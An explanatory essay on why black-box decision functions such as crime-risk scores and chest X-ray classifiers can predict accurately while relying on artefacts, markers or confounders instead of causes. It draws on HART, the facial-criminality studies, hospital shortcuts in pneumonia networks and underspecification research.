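# Black-box decision functions and the difficulty of establishing what causes their decisions

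## A crime-risk score that depends on diet and sleep position

A decision function is a rule that turns facts about a case into a score or a decision. Examples include a bank's rule for granting loans and a spam filter. Experts used to write such rules by hand. Today a computer program often derives them from records of past cases, which is called machine learning, and organisations use them to screen job applicants, assess insurance claims and advise courts on bail. Many of these learned rules are black boxes, meaning that an observer can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the rule gets from one to the other. Such a rule can predict well for years without anyone knowing which facts its predictions depend on, or why those facts would be related to the event it predicts.

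Suppose a police force trains a model on the records of several hundred thousand people to predict who will commit a crime in the next two years. The records include age and earlier convictions, but also grocery purchases and readings from sleep trackers. The model does well on people whose records were not used in training. An analyst then finds signs that the scores depend heavily on what people eat and whether they sleep on their back or their side. The force may have discovered something about crime, or the model may rely on an accident of how the records were put together. The force cannot tell which from the accuracy figure alone.

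Other writers have imagined similar cases. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) quotes the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who pictured marketers choosing which shoes to advertise by the fruit a person eats for breakfast, and police identifying likely troublemakers in a park by their hair or by how far apart they walk. Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at Oxford, described a medical case in *Scientific American*, in which a network trains on old mammograms, sorted by which women later developed breast cancer, and then examines tissue that appears healthy. If the network flags the tissue, the doctor does not know what the prediction is based on.

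### From records to a score

A feature is a property of a case that the model receives or computes, such as age or sleep position. The outcome is what the model's makers want to predict, here a future crime. Training data usually contain a recorded stand-in for the outcome, called the label, rather than the outcome itself. For crime, the label is usually an arrest or a conviction. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) raises the possibility that arrest rates across demographic groups do not represent the underlying rates of crime. If so, a model that predicts arrests very well can still predict crime rather badly.

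The makers of such a model choose the features, the labels and a broad family of possible rules, but not the rule itself. Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) explain in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* that a learning algorithm produces the decision function by searching that family for the settings that perform best on the labelled examples.

The main example is a real crime-risk model, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham Constabulary in England launched in 2017 to support officers' decisions about people in custody. HART sorts each person into one of three classes: a serious offence within two years, a lesser offence, or none. It has 509 decision trees, each of which applies a series of if-then tests to the person's record and votes for one class. The class with the most votes becomes the forecast. The 34 features cover demographics and criminal history,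 including two derived from the person's postcode. None of them records diet or sleep. The training data came from 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012, and a later check used 14,882 events from 2013.

Those 2013 events are held-out data, which developers keep out of training and use to measure how well the model predicts. Scantamburlo and colleagues set three conditions on what a good result can show. The held-out set must be large enough, it must have played no part in training, and future cases must arise in the same way as the held-out ones. The last condition is the most likely to fail unnoticed, because it concerns people who are not yet in the records.

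### Secrecy and complexity

Some decision functions are black boxes because their owners keep them secret. COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool that a private company sells to American courts and correctional agencies, does not use race as an explicit input, but it may rely on race through proxies, which are variables correlated with race. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* has to estimate the extent of that reliance without access to the scoring rule. Selbst and Barocas discuss two reasons companies keep such rules secret. The rule may be a valuable trade secret, and people who know it may manipulate their inputs. Both reasons can also apply to a rule written by hand, such as one a bank uses.

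Complexity closes a box in a different way. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that they defy practical inspection. Their minimum test for understanding, which they take from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, is whether a person can run the model in their head and say what it would do with a given input. They name four mathematical properties that bear on this, and diet can illustrate each of them:

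- In a linear model, every extra portion of vegetables changes the score by the same amount.
- In a monotonic model, the amount may vary but the direction stays the same, so more vegetables never push the score first down and then up.
- In a continuous model, a small change in diet never makes the score jump.
- The dimensionality of a model is the number of variables it considers, and nobody can picture how several hundred of them interact.

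A model that is nonlinear, non-monotonic and discontinuous in hundreds of variables fails Lipton's test even if every line of it is public.

Publishing the code therefore ends the secrecy but does little about the complexity. For a learned model, the code may not even contain the rule, since it mostly describes how to train and run the model. The rule is in the parameters, the numbers set during training. Publishing those as well does not help much. The robot ethicist Alan Winfield told Scientific American that one could in theory review every parameter of AlphaGo, the neural network that beat the go champion Lee Sedol, but even a programmer would learn little from them because what drives a decision is spread across a vast number of connections.

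HART shows the same thing on a smaller scale. If Durham had printed all 509 trees, a reader could have traced any person through any tree by hand, but still could not have said what part age plays in the forecasts generally. According to an account of HART that Scantamburlo and colleagues quote, models of this kind have millions of nested decision points, and the risk level comes from the combination of variables rather than from any variable alone.

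### Two causal questions

Suppose that the analyst overcomes both obstacles and can state plainly that the model gives higher scores to people who buy little fresh food and sleep on their back. The rule would still be puzzling. Selbst and Barocas use a separate word, "nonintuitive", for a model whose statistical relationships are fully visible even though nobody can sensibly explain why those relationships exist. Asking why the model gives somebody a high score can now mean asking which inputs raised the score or why those inputs are statistically related to crime, and evidence that answers one question does not answer the other.

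Both meanings depend on the idea of an intervention, which means setting one thing to a chosen value while leaving alone whatever would normally determine it. A nurse who turns a patient onto his side intervenes on sleep position, while a researcher who compares patients who happen to sleep on their side with those who sleep on their back only observes it. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, report that scientists still debate the nature of causality, but that on a popular view a relationship is causal if intervening to change one variable also changes the other.

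A cause of the decision is a feature, or a component inside the model, whose change by intervention changes the model's output. Write *f* for the decision function, *d* and *d′* for two diets, and *r* for the rest of a person's record. Diet is a cause of the decision about that person if, for some alternative diet *d′*,

*f*(*d*, *r*) ≠ *f*(*d′*, *r*).

A cause of the outcome is a feature of the world whose change by intervention changes how often the outcome occurs. Diet is a cause of crime if, for some pair of diets,

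P(crime | do(diet = *d*)) ≠ P(crime | do(diet = *d′*)),

where "do" marks that somebody has set the diet. Without the "do", P(crime | diet = *d*) is just the frequency of crime among people who happen to eat that way. Ordinary training data supply that plain frequency and nothing more.

An analyst can study what causes the model's decisions using only the model and its records, by altering the records and running the model again, though this is harder than it sounds. Studying the model cannot show whether diet affects crime, because that depends on people rather than the program.

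Some researchers conflate the causes of a model's decision with the causes of the behavior it predicts. *Interpreting Criminal Charge Prediction and Its Algorithmic Bias* (2021) describes a neural network that predicts the severity of a person's next crime from their criminal history. It separates correlation, which depends on the data, from what it calls causality, which depends on the model and measures how much an earlier crime level contributes to the network's decision. This kind of causality concerns only the decision, but the paper then cites it as "algorithmic causality", alongside the correlations, as a sign that suspects tend to commit further crimes of a similar level. An unwary reader could conclude that the network's results show that earlier crimes cause later ones.

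For diet, the two questions allow four combinations.

| Does the score depend on diet? | Does diet influence crime? | What this means for a person with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A better diet would lower both the score and the chance of offending. |
| Yes | No | A change of diet would lower the score and leave the chance of offending where it was. |
| No | Yes | A better diet would make offending less likely, and the score would not reflect it. |
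| No | No | Advice about food would be useless for either purpose. |

The first two rows are relevant to the fear of manipulation. A firm that hides its scoring rule to prevent "gaming" assumes that people can change the input without changing the outcome it predicts. Selbst and Barocas point out that changing one's behaviour to get a better score may also change the likelihood of the event, and they doubt that this should be called gaming. Whether a person who eats better to lower their risk score is gaming the model or becoming less likely to commit a crime depends on whether diet affects crime, which the firm may not know.

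*Wrong side of the tracks* (2014) argues that causal reasoning is central to how people justify rewards and hold one another responsible, and that the most successful algorithms don't provide causal explanations. If a defendant's score is high because of how he sleeps, he cannot tell whether the court is penalizing him for something he does or for something that merely happens to people in his circumstances.

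### Artefacts, stable markers and causes

If the model uses diet and sleep position, and both correlate with the label in the data, each may be an artefact, a stable marker or a cause of the outcome.

An artefact is an association that disappears outside the data in which it was found. The teaching site Calling Bullshit analyses a real example from crime prediction, a classifier that was supposed to distinguish criminals from other men by their faces. The roughly 1,100 pictures of non-criminals came from the web, presumably from professional pages. The 730 pictures of criminals came from the police, and 330 of those showed wanted suspects. Any consistent difference between professional-page pictures and identity photographs would separate the two groups, regardless of the men's facial features. Sleep position could be a similar artefact in the hypothetical model. If the readings for people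 with a criminal record came from cameras in custody cells, and everybody else's came from trackers at home, the model might be detecting how the width of a cell bench affects the way people lie. Testing it on held-out data from the same two sources would not reveal the error.

A stable marker is a feature that keeps predicting the outcome in new data without causing it. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night. The phase of the moon is their common cause, a third factor that influences both the feature and the outcome. A model could therefore predict the tide fairly well from the light, and would continue to do so, even though moving the water would not change the light.

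Skipping breakfast could predict offending without causing it if insecure housing contributes to both. In an invented example, half the people in a town have insecure housing. Of these, 60% skip breakfast and 20% offend, compared with 20% and 5% of the other half. Within each half, breakfast makes no difference to offending. About 16% of the people who skip breakfast therefore offend, compared with 10% of those who eat it, so a model given data on breakfast but not housing will predict better than one given neither. If the town then serves breakfast to everybody, the overall rate of offending stays at 12.5%.

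A marker can also be an effect of what it predicts. Scantamburlo and colleagues discuss the home pregnancy test, which people accept even though the hormones it measures do not cause the pregnancy. They contrast it with an imagined test that searches a person's email for phrases such as "morning sickness". That test might work in the general population but fail entirely on the inboxes of medical students. A marker is therefore stable only for a certain range of places and people, and one that holds across three towns may still fail in a fourth.

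Diet could also be a cause of crime, and researchers have run trials to test this. Poor diet might both raise the risk of offending slightly and indicate poverty, which raises it more. A model trained to predict offending would then combine the two effects into a single weight.

People usually call an association they distrust "spurious", and machine-learning papers use the word loosely. Of the 287 papers Bell and Wang examined, only 12 (4%) used a causal definition. The others called a correlation spurious because it did not generalise to unseen data (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), was harmful (28%) or was something a human would not use (18%), and some gave more than one reason. Bell and Wang illustrate the ambiguity with a network that was supposed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient. All four reasons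 apply to the token, so the ambiguity does not matter in that case. They may not all apply to diet, which might generalise well, might strike a criminologist as irrelevant, and might or might not affect crime.

The older statistical sense of "spurious correlation" is the useful one for the crime model. The term here means an association between a feature and an outcome that does not come from the feature's effect on the outcome. Artefacts and stable markers are both spurious in this sense, so a spurious correlation can still predict the outcome well. Whether a forecaster needs more than a predictive correlation is a separate dispute.

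### Why intuition does not settle the matter

Sleep position is an odd enough input to justify investigation, but its oddness alone does not justify the natural reaction of discarding it. The data scientist Rayid Ghani told Built In that if an explanation showed that a medical model relied heavily on the day of the week on which patients came in, people would know to be suspicious. But the day of admission could affect how patients fare, for instance if fewer senior doctors work at weekends. Selbst and Barocas argue that causal relationships in human behaviour can be as strange as anything a model finds in old data. They list mood, food and amount of sleep among the things that cause a person to act. Restricting a model to true causes would therefore not make it intuitive.

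Features that look relevant can also mislead. Asthma is plainly relevant to pneumonia, and Selbst and Barocas retell how Rich Caruana and colleagues found a model that associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real, because patients with asthma monitored their breathing, came to hospital earlier and got faster, more focused treatment. If a hospital had sent these patients home because of their low scores, it would have removed the care that made the scores low.

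Features that belong to criminology can also predict re-arrest without causing it. *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) gives the example of antisocial cognition, roughly a habit of thinking in ways that favour crime, which might strongly predict re-arrest. In the situation it describes, intensive policing produces both the cognition and the re-arrests, so treating people's thinking would leave the number of re-arrests unchanged. Most judges would question sleep position on a risk form while few would question antisocial cognition, although neither need be a cause of re-arrest.

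A plausible explanation offers little protection against a misleading predictor. A well-known study found that parole boards granted parole most often at the start of the day and just after a break, and a news article in Nature suggested that judges granted it less often at other times because they were tired or hungry. *The Perils of Advocacy* (2023) uses the case as an example of a proxy variable that only appears to be a good predictor. The hunger explanation is easy to believe because everyone has been hungry, but that familiarity is not evidence about parole boards.

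Intuition works in some cases. Anyone who knew a little about asthma and pneumonia could see that the asthma finding was wrong. But Selbst and Barocas ask what would have happened if the pneumonia model had depended on skin cancer instead. No doctor would have been able to explain that intuitively, and dismissing it as an artefact for that reason alone would have been a mistake. A criminologist who finds that a risk score depends on sleep position is in much the same situation.

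## How training brings incidental features into a decision

In the hypothetical police force, nobody decided that sleep position should count towards a person's score. It became a factor during training, when an algorithm searched for the rule that best fitted the records. Only the average distance between the scores and the labels guides this search, and a feature can reduce that distance for reasons unrelated to why people commit crimes.

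### Minimising the average error

Training starts with a table of labelled cases. Each row holds one person's features, *x*, and a label, *y*, which is 1 if the police re-arrested that person within two years and 0 if they did not. The makers choose a family of possible rules and a loss function, *L*, which turns the gap between a score and a label into a penalty. One common choice is the squared gap. A score of 0.3 then costs (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 for somebody the police re-arrested and 0.3² = 0.09 for somebody they did not. The algorithm looks for the rule *f* that makes the average penalty over all *n* people as small as possible:

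minimise (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*y*ᵢ, *f*(*x*ᵢ)), with the sum running over *i* = 1, …, *n*.

A neural network usually begins with random parameters, so its early scores are useless. The training algorithm computes scores for a batch of people and works out, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average penalty. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the penalty and repeats this with the next batch. Developers often stop when the scores no longer improve on a separate set of cases. The parameters at that point define the decision function. The algorithm builds HART's decision trees differently, one if-then test at a time, but the labels still determine which tests it keeps.

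What the makers really want is a small error on people who are not in the table. Lecture notes on data mining from Carnegie Mellon University write the expected error of a rule *s* as

E[*ℓ*(*Y*, *s*(*X*))] = ∫ *p*(*x*) ( ∫ *ℓ*(*y*, *s*(*x*)) *p*(*y* | *x*) d*y* ) d*x*.

Apart from the rule and the penalty, this formula contains only *p*(*x*), how common each combination of features is, and *p*(*y* | *x*), how often each label occurs among people with that combination. Both are frequencies, without the "do" that marks an intervention. With squared loss, the best possible rule returns the frequency of re-arrest among people with features *x*. If diet causes crime in one town and is only correlated with it in another, but the frequencies are the same, training will produce the same rule in both.

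Changing the penalty for each kind of error affects who gets a high score, but it does not make the algorithm favor causes over other features. Senior officers at Durham helped to decide how much worse it was for HART to underestimate a dangerous person than to overestimate a harmless one, and Scantamburlo and colleagues report that the model makes roughly two "cautious" errors for each "dangerous" one.

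### Where an association can come from

The simplest possibility is that the feature affects the outcome. Suppose sleeping on the back disturbs some people's breathing, the lost sleep makes them irritable, and a few of them get into fights. Back-sleeping would then predict assault because it contributes to it, and the model would be using a causal link that criminologists would want to know about.

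The behavior being predicted can also cause the feature. A man who burgles houses at night will probably sleep during the day and eat at odd hours. If his grocery records cover the period in which he was offending, late meals will predict burglary because the burglary caused them, so changing his mealtimes would not stop him from burgling.

The feature and the outcome may also have a common cause, as skipping breakfast and offending did in the town with insecure housing. A second invented town illustrates what training does with such an association. It has 10,000 people, of whom 2,000 are poor. Sixty percent of the poor skip breakfast, compared with 20% of the others. The police re-arrest 30% of the poor and 10% of the others, whether or not they eat breakfast.

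| Group | Skip breakfast | Re-arrests among skippers | Eat breakfast | Re-arrests among eaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (2,000) | 1,200 | 360 | 800 | 240 |
| Others (8,000) | 1,600 | 160 | 6,400 | 640 |
| Everybody (10,000) | 2,800 | 520 (18.6%) | 7,200 | 880 (12.2%) |

Skipping breakfast doesn't affect whether anyone in this town is re-arrested, but the re-arrest rate is about 50% higher among people who skip it. Without any features, the best a model can do is give everyone a score of 0.14, the overall rate, for an average squared error of 0.1204. If the model receives breakfast, it can give skippers 0.186 and everyone else 0.122, which lowers the error to 0.1196. The algorithm uses breakfast because it lowers the error, even though the improvement is tiny. If the model receives poverty instead, the error falls to 0.1140, and adding breakfast doesn't lower it further.

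Recording poverty would solve the force's problem only if the record were accurate. Suppose it identifies a random half of the poor and lists the other half with everybody else. Among the 9,000 people not marked as poor, the re-arrest rate is 15.5% for those who skip breakfast and 11.2% for those who eat it. Skipping breakfast still helps predict the poverty that the record missed, so a model trained on both features will use both. Researchers who try to adjust for a common cause have the same difficulty.

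The way people get into the records can also create an association, even if none exists in the population. Suppose that 40% of people sleep on their back, whether or not the police have arrested them. The database contains all 1,000 people with an arrest. Of the 9,000 without one, it contains only those who attended a sleep clinic, which saw half of the back-sleepers and a tenth of the side-sleepers. The database then holds 2,200 back-sleepers, of whom 18% have an arrest, and 1,140 side-sleepers, of whom 53% do. A model trained on it would treat sleeping on one's side as a strong sign of crime. Scantamburlo and colleagues note that HART's records are also selected, because they can include only people whose later behaviour the police could observe, which leaves out suspects who stayed in jail.

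Because the label is an arrest, some features will predict what the police do rather than what the person does. Suppose people who buy late takeaways on a heavily patrolled street and people who cook at home use illegal drugs at the same rate, 20%. If the police arrest one in ten drug users in the first group and one in fifty in the second, the arrest rates are 2% and 0.4%. The model would give takeaway customers a score five times as high, and those scores would be accurate forecasts of arrest.

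Information about the label may also leak into a feature. Suppose the grocery records cover the same two years as the arrests. Somebody who spent three weeks in a cell bought no food in that time, and the gap in his purchases reveals the arrest. The model would do very well in tests but be useless for forecasting, because the gap does not exist yet when the forecast is made. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe a medical equivalent in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the chest tube that doctors inserted to treat it, so a network may learn to detect the tube. The network could then miss the condition in an emergency department, where new patients have no tube yet.

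### A thousand irrelevant habits

Some associations arise by chance. Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 habits, none of which has any connection with crime, and calls a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. On average, 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 habits will pass, all of them false positives. If the tests are independent, the probability that none passes is about 5 in 10²³.

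The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005. The expected number of false findings falls from 50 to 0.05, so at most about one such search in twenty would produce any. But the correction also hides weak effects that are real. A difference between two groups now has to exceed about four times its standard error (the typical size of its random variation), up from about twice. The analyst therefore needs roughly four times as many people for a difference of a given size to pass.

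The corrected threshold does not rule out the other sources of association, because a tiny p-value means only that a pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. In the breakfast example, the gap between 18.6% and 12.2% is more than eight times its standard error, so it would easily pass the threshold even though breakfast has no effect.

Machine learning makes coincidences harder to count because the algorithm usually adjusts all the weights together instead of testing each feature separately. According to the Carnegie Mellon notes, most methods tend to find a relationship even if none exists. In a linear model whose true weights are all zero, the weights estimated from finite data will still differ from zero. The notes list two exceptions, the lasso and pruned decision trees, which can discard features entirely.

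The analyst's choices add to the number of comparisons. The label could be arrest or conviction, for any crime or only for violent crime, within one, two or three years. That gives 12 versions of the outcome. Testing each version against 1,000 irrelevant habits takes 12,000 tests and should produce about 600 false findings, even if the analyst reports only the version that worked best.

Testing on new data removes most coincidental correlations. If an analyst retests 50 of them on new people, only two or three should pass again at the 5% level. Coincidental correlations are the easiest to remove this way. Those that come from a common cause will usually appear again in the new data, and so will those that come from a difference in how somebody collected the records, if they collected the new ones the same way.

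### Photographs of convicted men

Wu and Zhang (2016) trained four kinds of classifier to identify "criminal" faces, and later defended the work in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. They used 1,856 identity photographs, some from the police and some from the web, of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 without facial hair or scars. They cut out each face, shrank it to 80 by 80 pixels, removed the colour and evened out the brightness. They tested each classifier on photographs held out from that round of training. The best, a neural network, was right 89.51% of the time, compared with about 61% for calling every man innocent.

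The researchers checked whether the result was a coincidence by giving the faces random labels and training again, and accuracy fell to 48%. They also added random noise to the pictures to check whether the classifiers were detecting traces of particular cameras. When the noise was strong enough to see, the network's accuracy dropped to 76.88%, still well above guessing.

Neither check addresses the possibility that the two groups of men had different expressions. Wu and Zhang found that the criminals had a more curved upper lip, a narrower angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth, and slightly less distance between the eyes. Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning* attributes the first two differences to the non-criminals' smiles. A smile straightens the upper lip and spreads the corners of the mouth, and people tend to look pleasant in a picture for a company website. The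 classifier may have been separating faint smiles from blank faces.

Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for obvious expressions such as smiling, though not for faint ones. Their Chinese students and colleagues did not see smiles in the non-criminal faces, only a more relaxed look. Wu and Zhang also stressed that the police pictures were ordinary government identity photographs and that organisations such as law firms and estate agents had taken most of the others for their websites.

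This reply does not resolve the problem, because a difference between relaxed and strained faces would explain the result as well as smiling would. Wu and Zhang also conceded that they had no information about the men's social status and speculated that accuracy would drop if they could control for it. If so, status would affect both how the photograph looked and whether the man was convicted. Wu and Zhang called it a "serious oversight" to have treated convictions as proof of who is a criminal. Calling Bullshit had suggested that a classifier might detect the kind of face that courts are inclined to convict, and cited research in which juries found unattractive defendants guilty more often.

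Their objection to the press coverage was sounder. Assuming a crime rate of 0.36% and a false-alarm rate of 7%, they calculated that a man the classifier flagged would have only a 4.39% chance of being a criminal.

Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, tested how accurate a classifier can be when it relies on differences between photo collections. They took 1,721 police mugshots and 1,721 pictures from a general collection of faces, and trained a simple classifier on 60% of them. It classified the rest with 95.86% accuracy. They then gave it 689 portraits from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, and it labelled 63% of them criminal. The experiment shows that a difference in source is enough to produce such accuracy. It does not prove that Wu and Zhang's network relied on such a difference, and their two sets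 of identity photographs were probably more alike than mugshots and general portraits.

The problem was more blatant in a later paper by Hashemi and Hall, who reported 97% accuracy. Bowyer and colleagues found that all of its pictures of criminals were scans of printed photographs in one file format, while all the others were direct photographs in another format. During review, one of the paper's authors told them that he and his coauthor had agreed to retract it. Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any image study in which the images for each label come from a different source. They would find a comparison of identical twins more convincing if only one twin in each pair had been convicted.

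### An X-ray network that recognised the hospital

Zech and colleagues could study the same problem in more detail because they had 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: Mount Sinai in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University's network. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two places combined, 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone, and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone. Its AUC in Indiana was 0.815. The combined score was higher than either separate score because the network could also raise it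 by ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. Ranking patients only by hospital, without using the image, gave an AUC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. The metal tokens on the patients helped, but covering them would not have been enough to hide the hospital. In a sample of NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 regions on average.

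To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
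| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, identifying the hospital did not help the network predict pneumonia, and it performed about equally well everywhere. As the hospital became more predictive of pneumonia, the network performed better at the hospitals it was trained on and, broadly, worse in Indiana. This is much stronger evidence than the dispute over faces produced, because Zech and colleagues changed the suspected source of the association themselves and found that the results changed with it.

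The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. Networks trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at that hospital. Mount Sinai's very high pneumonia rate, which made the hospital a good predictor, came partly from how its X-rays were selected and labelled. Most came from portable machines, which doctors order for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the software that labelled the reports counted a mention of possible pneumonia as a case.

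Using data from only one hospital would not necessarily have helped. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their portable X-rays apart every time. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The crime model could have the same problem if two police districts with different arrest rates bought different brands of sleep tracker. The model could identify the district from quirks in each device's data, and an analyst would see only that the scores depended on sleep.

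### Newer models

These problems also appeared in networks built after 2018. Some developers of COVID-19 detectors combined positive X-rays from one dataset with negative ones from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes this as close to the worst possible confounding, meaning that an image's source nearly determines its label.

A later experiment, reported in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (Hill, Koback and Schilling, 2024), trained networks to tell from a knee X-ray whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans. ZME Science gives accuracies of 73% for beer and 63% for beans, which are hard to judge without knowing how many patients avoided each. No one expects a knee X-ray to show whether a patient eats beans. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you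 drink beer*, the networks used differences in equipment and markers of the clinical site. Attempts to remove these clues had little success because the networks then relied on other patterns. The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

*Mask of Truth* reports experiments in which researchers covered parts of medical images and found that networks could rely on irrelevant regions. The evidence was strong for chest X-rays. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the performance figures did not indicate a problem. The network may have used the right features, or it may have used irrelevant ones within the relevant region.

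Researchers have since extended this concern to models that developers reuse for many tasks. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for detecting shortcuts in embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a pre-trained model converts images. If an embedding contains traces of the hospital, every classifier built on it can use them, whether it detects pneumonia or a broken rib. The framework's existence does not show how many current models have this problem. But developers still train such classifiers by minimising average error, and using the hospital will lower that error wherever it helps to predict the label.

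## Why accurate prediction does not reveal what a model relies on

The X-ray network trained at Mount Sinai and the NIH used the hospital an X-ray came from because doing so lowered its error considerably. But when two features carry nearly the same information, many rules fit the records about equally well, some using one feature and some the other. Developers cannot tell from a model's accuracy which of these rules it learned.

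### Two features that always agree

Suppose the police force's records give each person a diet score, *D*, and an income score, *I*, both measured from the average. Suppose also that the two numbers are the same for everybody in the records, because people who earn more buy more fresh food. A linear model with weights *u* and *v* then reduces to a single term:

*f* = 0.14 − *uD* − *vI* = 0.14 − (*u* + *v*)*D*.

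Only the sum of the weights affects the predictions. If a sum of 0.10 fits best, every way of splitting it between diet and income gives each person in the records the same score. The scores differ only when someone's diet changes and their income does not.

| Weight on diet (*u*) | Weight on income (*v*) | Score of an average person | Score if only the diet improves by one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
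| 0.10 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Diet is a cause of the decision in three of these four models and has no effect in the other. In the last of the four, eating better raises the score. All four have the same error on the training data and on any held-out data in which diet and income still agree.

How the force's model splits the weight between the two features may depend on chance. When the features are identical, a small change in *u* affects the average penalty exactly as much as the same change in *v*. Each training step therefore moves both weights by the same amount, so the difference between their random starting values never changes. If training starts at *u* = 0.03 and *v* = −0.01, it ends at 0.07 and 0.03. If it starts at −0.04 and 0.06, it ends at 0 and 0.10, so the model ignores diet.

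Real features rarely agree perfectly, but the problem remains when they nearly do. If *D* and *I* have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of *ρ*, moving an amount *δ* of weight from one to the other produces a mean squared change in the scores of 2*δ*²(1 − *ρ*). Suppose the correlation is 0.98 and the best linear model puts all the weight on income. Moving all of it to diet then adds only 0.0004 to a mean squared error of about 0.11. Random variation in the comparison would be about as large as that difference in a test on 1,000 people, though a test on 100,000 would detect it easily. If the features agree perfectly, no number of similar records will help, and the force would need records of people who earn little and eat well.

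### The Rashomon set

Many different models can predict the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in his 2001 paper *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, after the Japanese film in which witnesses to a death give very different accounts of it. His example was a search for the best linear model that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the models come within 1% of the lowest error. Each of these models suggests a different account of which variables matter.

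Researchers now call the collection of nearly equally good models a Rashomon set. For a family of rules *F*, an average error *R* and a tolerance *ε*, it is

{ *f* in *F* : *R*(*f*) ≤ *R*(*f*\*) + *ε* },

where *f*\* is the best rule in the family. The set depends on all three choices, so a feature that every good linear model uses may be unnecessary in a larger family.

An analyst can examine many nearly optimal models instead of only one. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* uses 7,214 records of American defendants to generate 350 such models from six yes-or-no features, and assesses how important race is for predicting who will reoffend. If a feature matters in all the good models, the analyst has grounds to say that models of this type cannot predict well without it. If it matters in only some of them, its weight in the chosen model is weak evidence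 about the data.

### Fifty networks that differed only in their random seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied what happens when such models are used outside the conditions they were trained in. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. One of these models may have a defect that another does not. They distinguish this from failures like the one with the X-rays, where using the hospital did give the best available predictions. In that case, networks trained in the same way should all have much the same defect.

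Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person passes on the disease at a rate *β* per day and stays infectious for *D* days on average. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*. A forecaster can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not *β* or *D* separately. For instance, *β* = 0.2 with *D* = 10 and *β* = 0.6 with *D* = 2 both give growth of 0.1 per day, so a forecaster cannot tell from the early counts which pair is right, however well both fit. But about 15% of the population is infected at the peak under the first pair, compared with about 1.5% under the second.

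In their main image test, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the same network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the starting parameters. The researchers then tested the copies on ordinary photographs held out from training, distorted versions of those photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

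| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

The networks' accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and their accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which would do best on pixelated ones. Equally accurate networks also disagreed about many individual images. On average, two networks gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of the ObjectNet ones. The problem persisted in a larger model with more extensive pre-training, although that model was much more accurate throughout.

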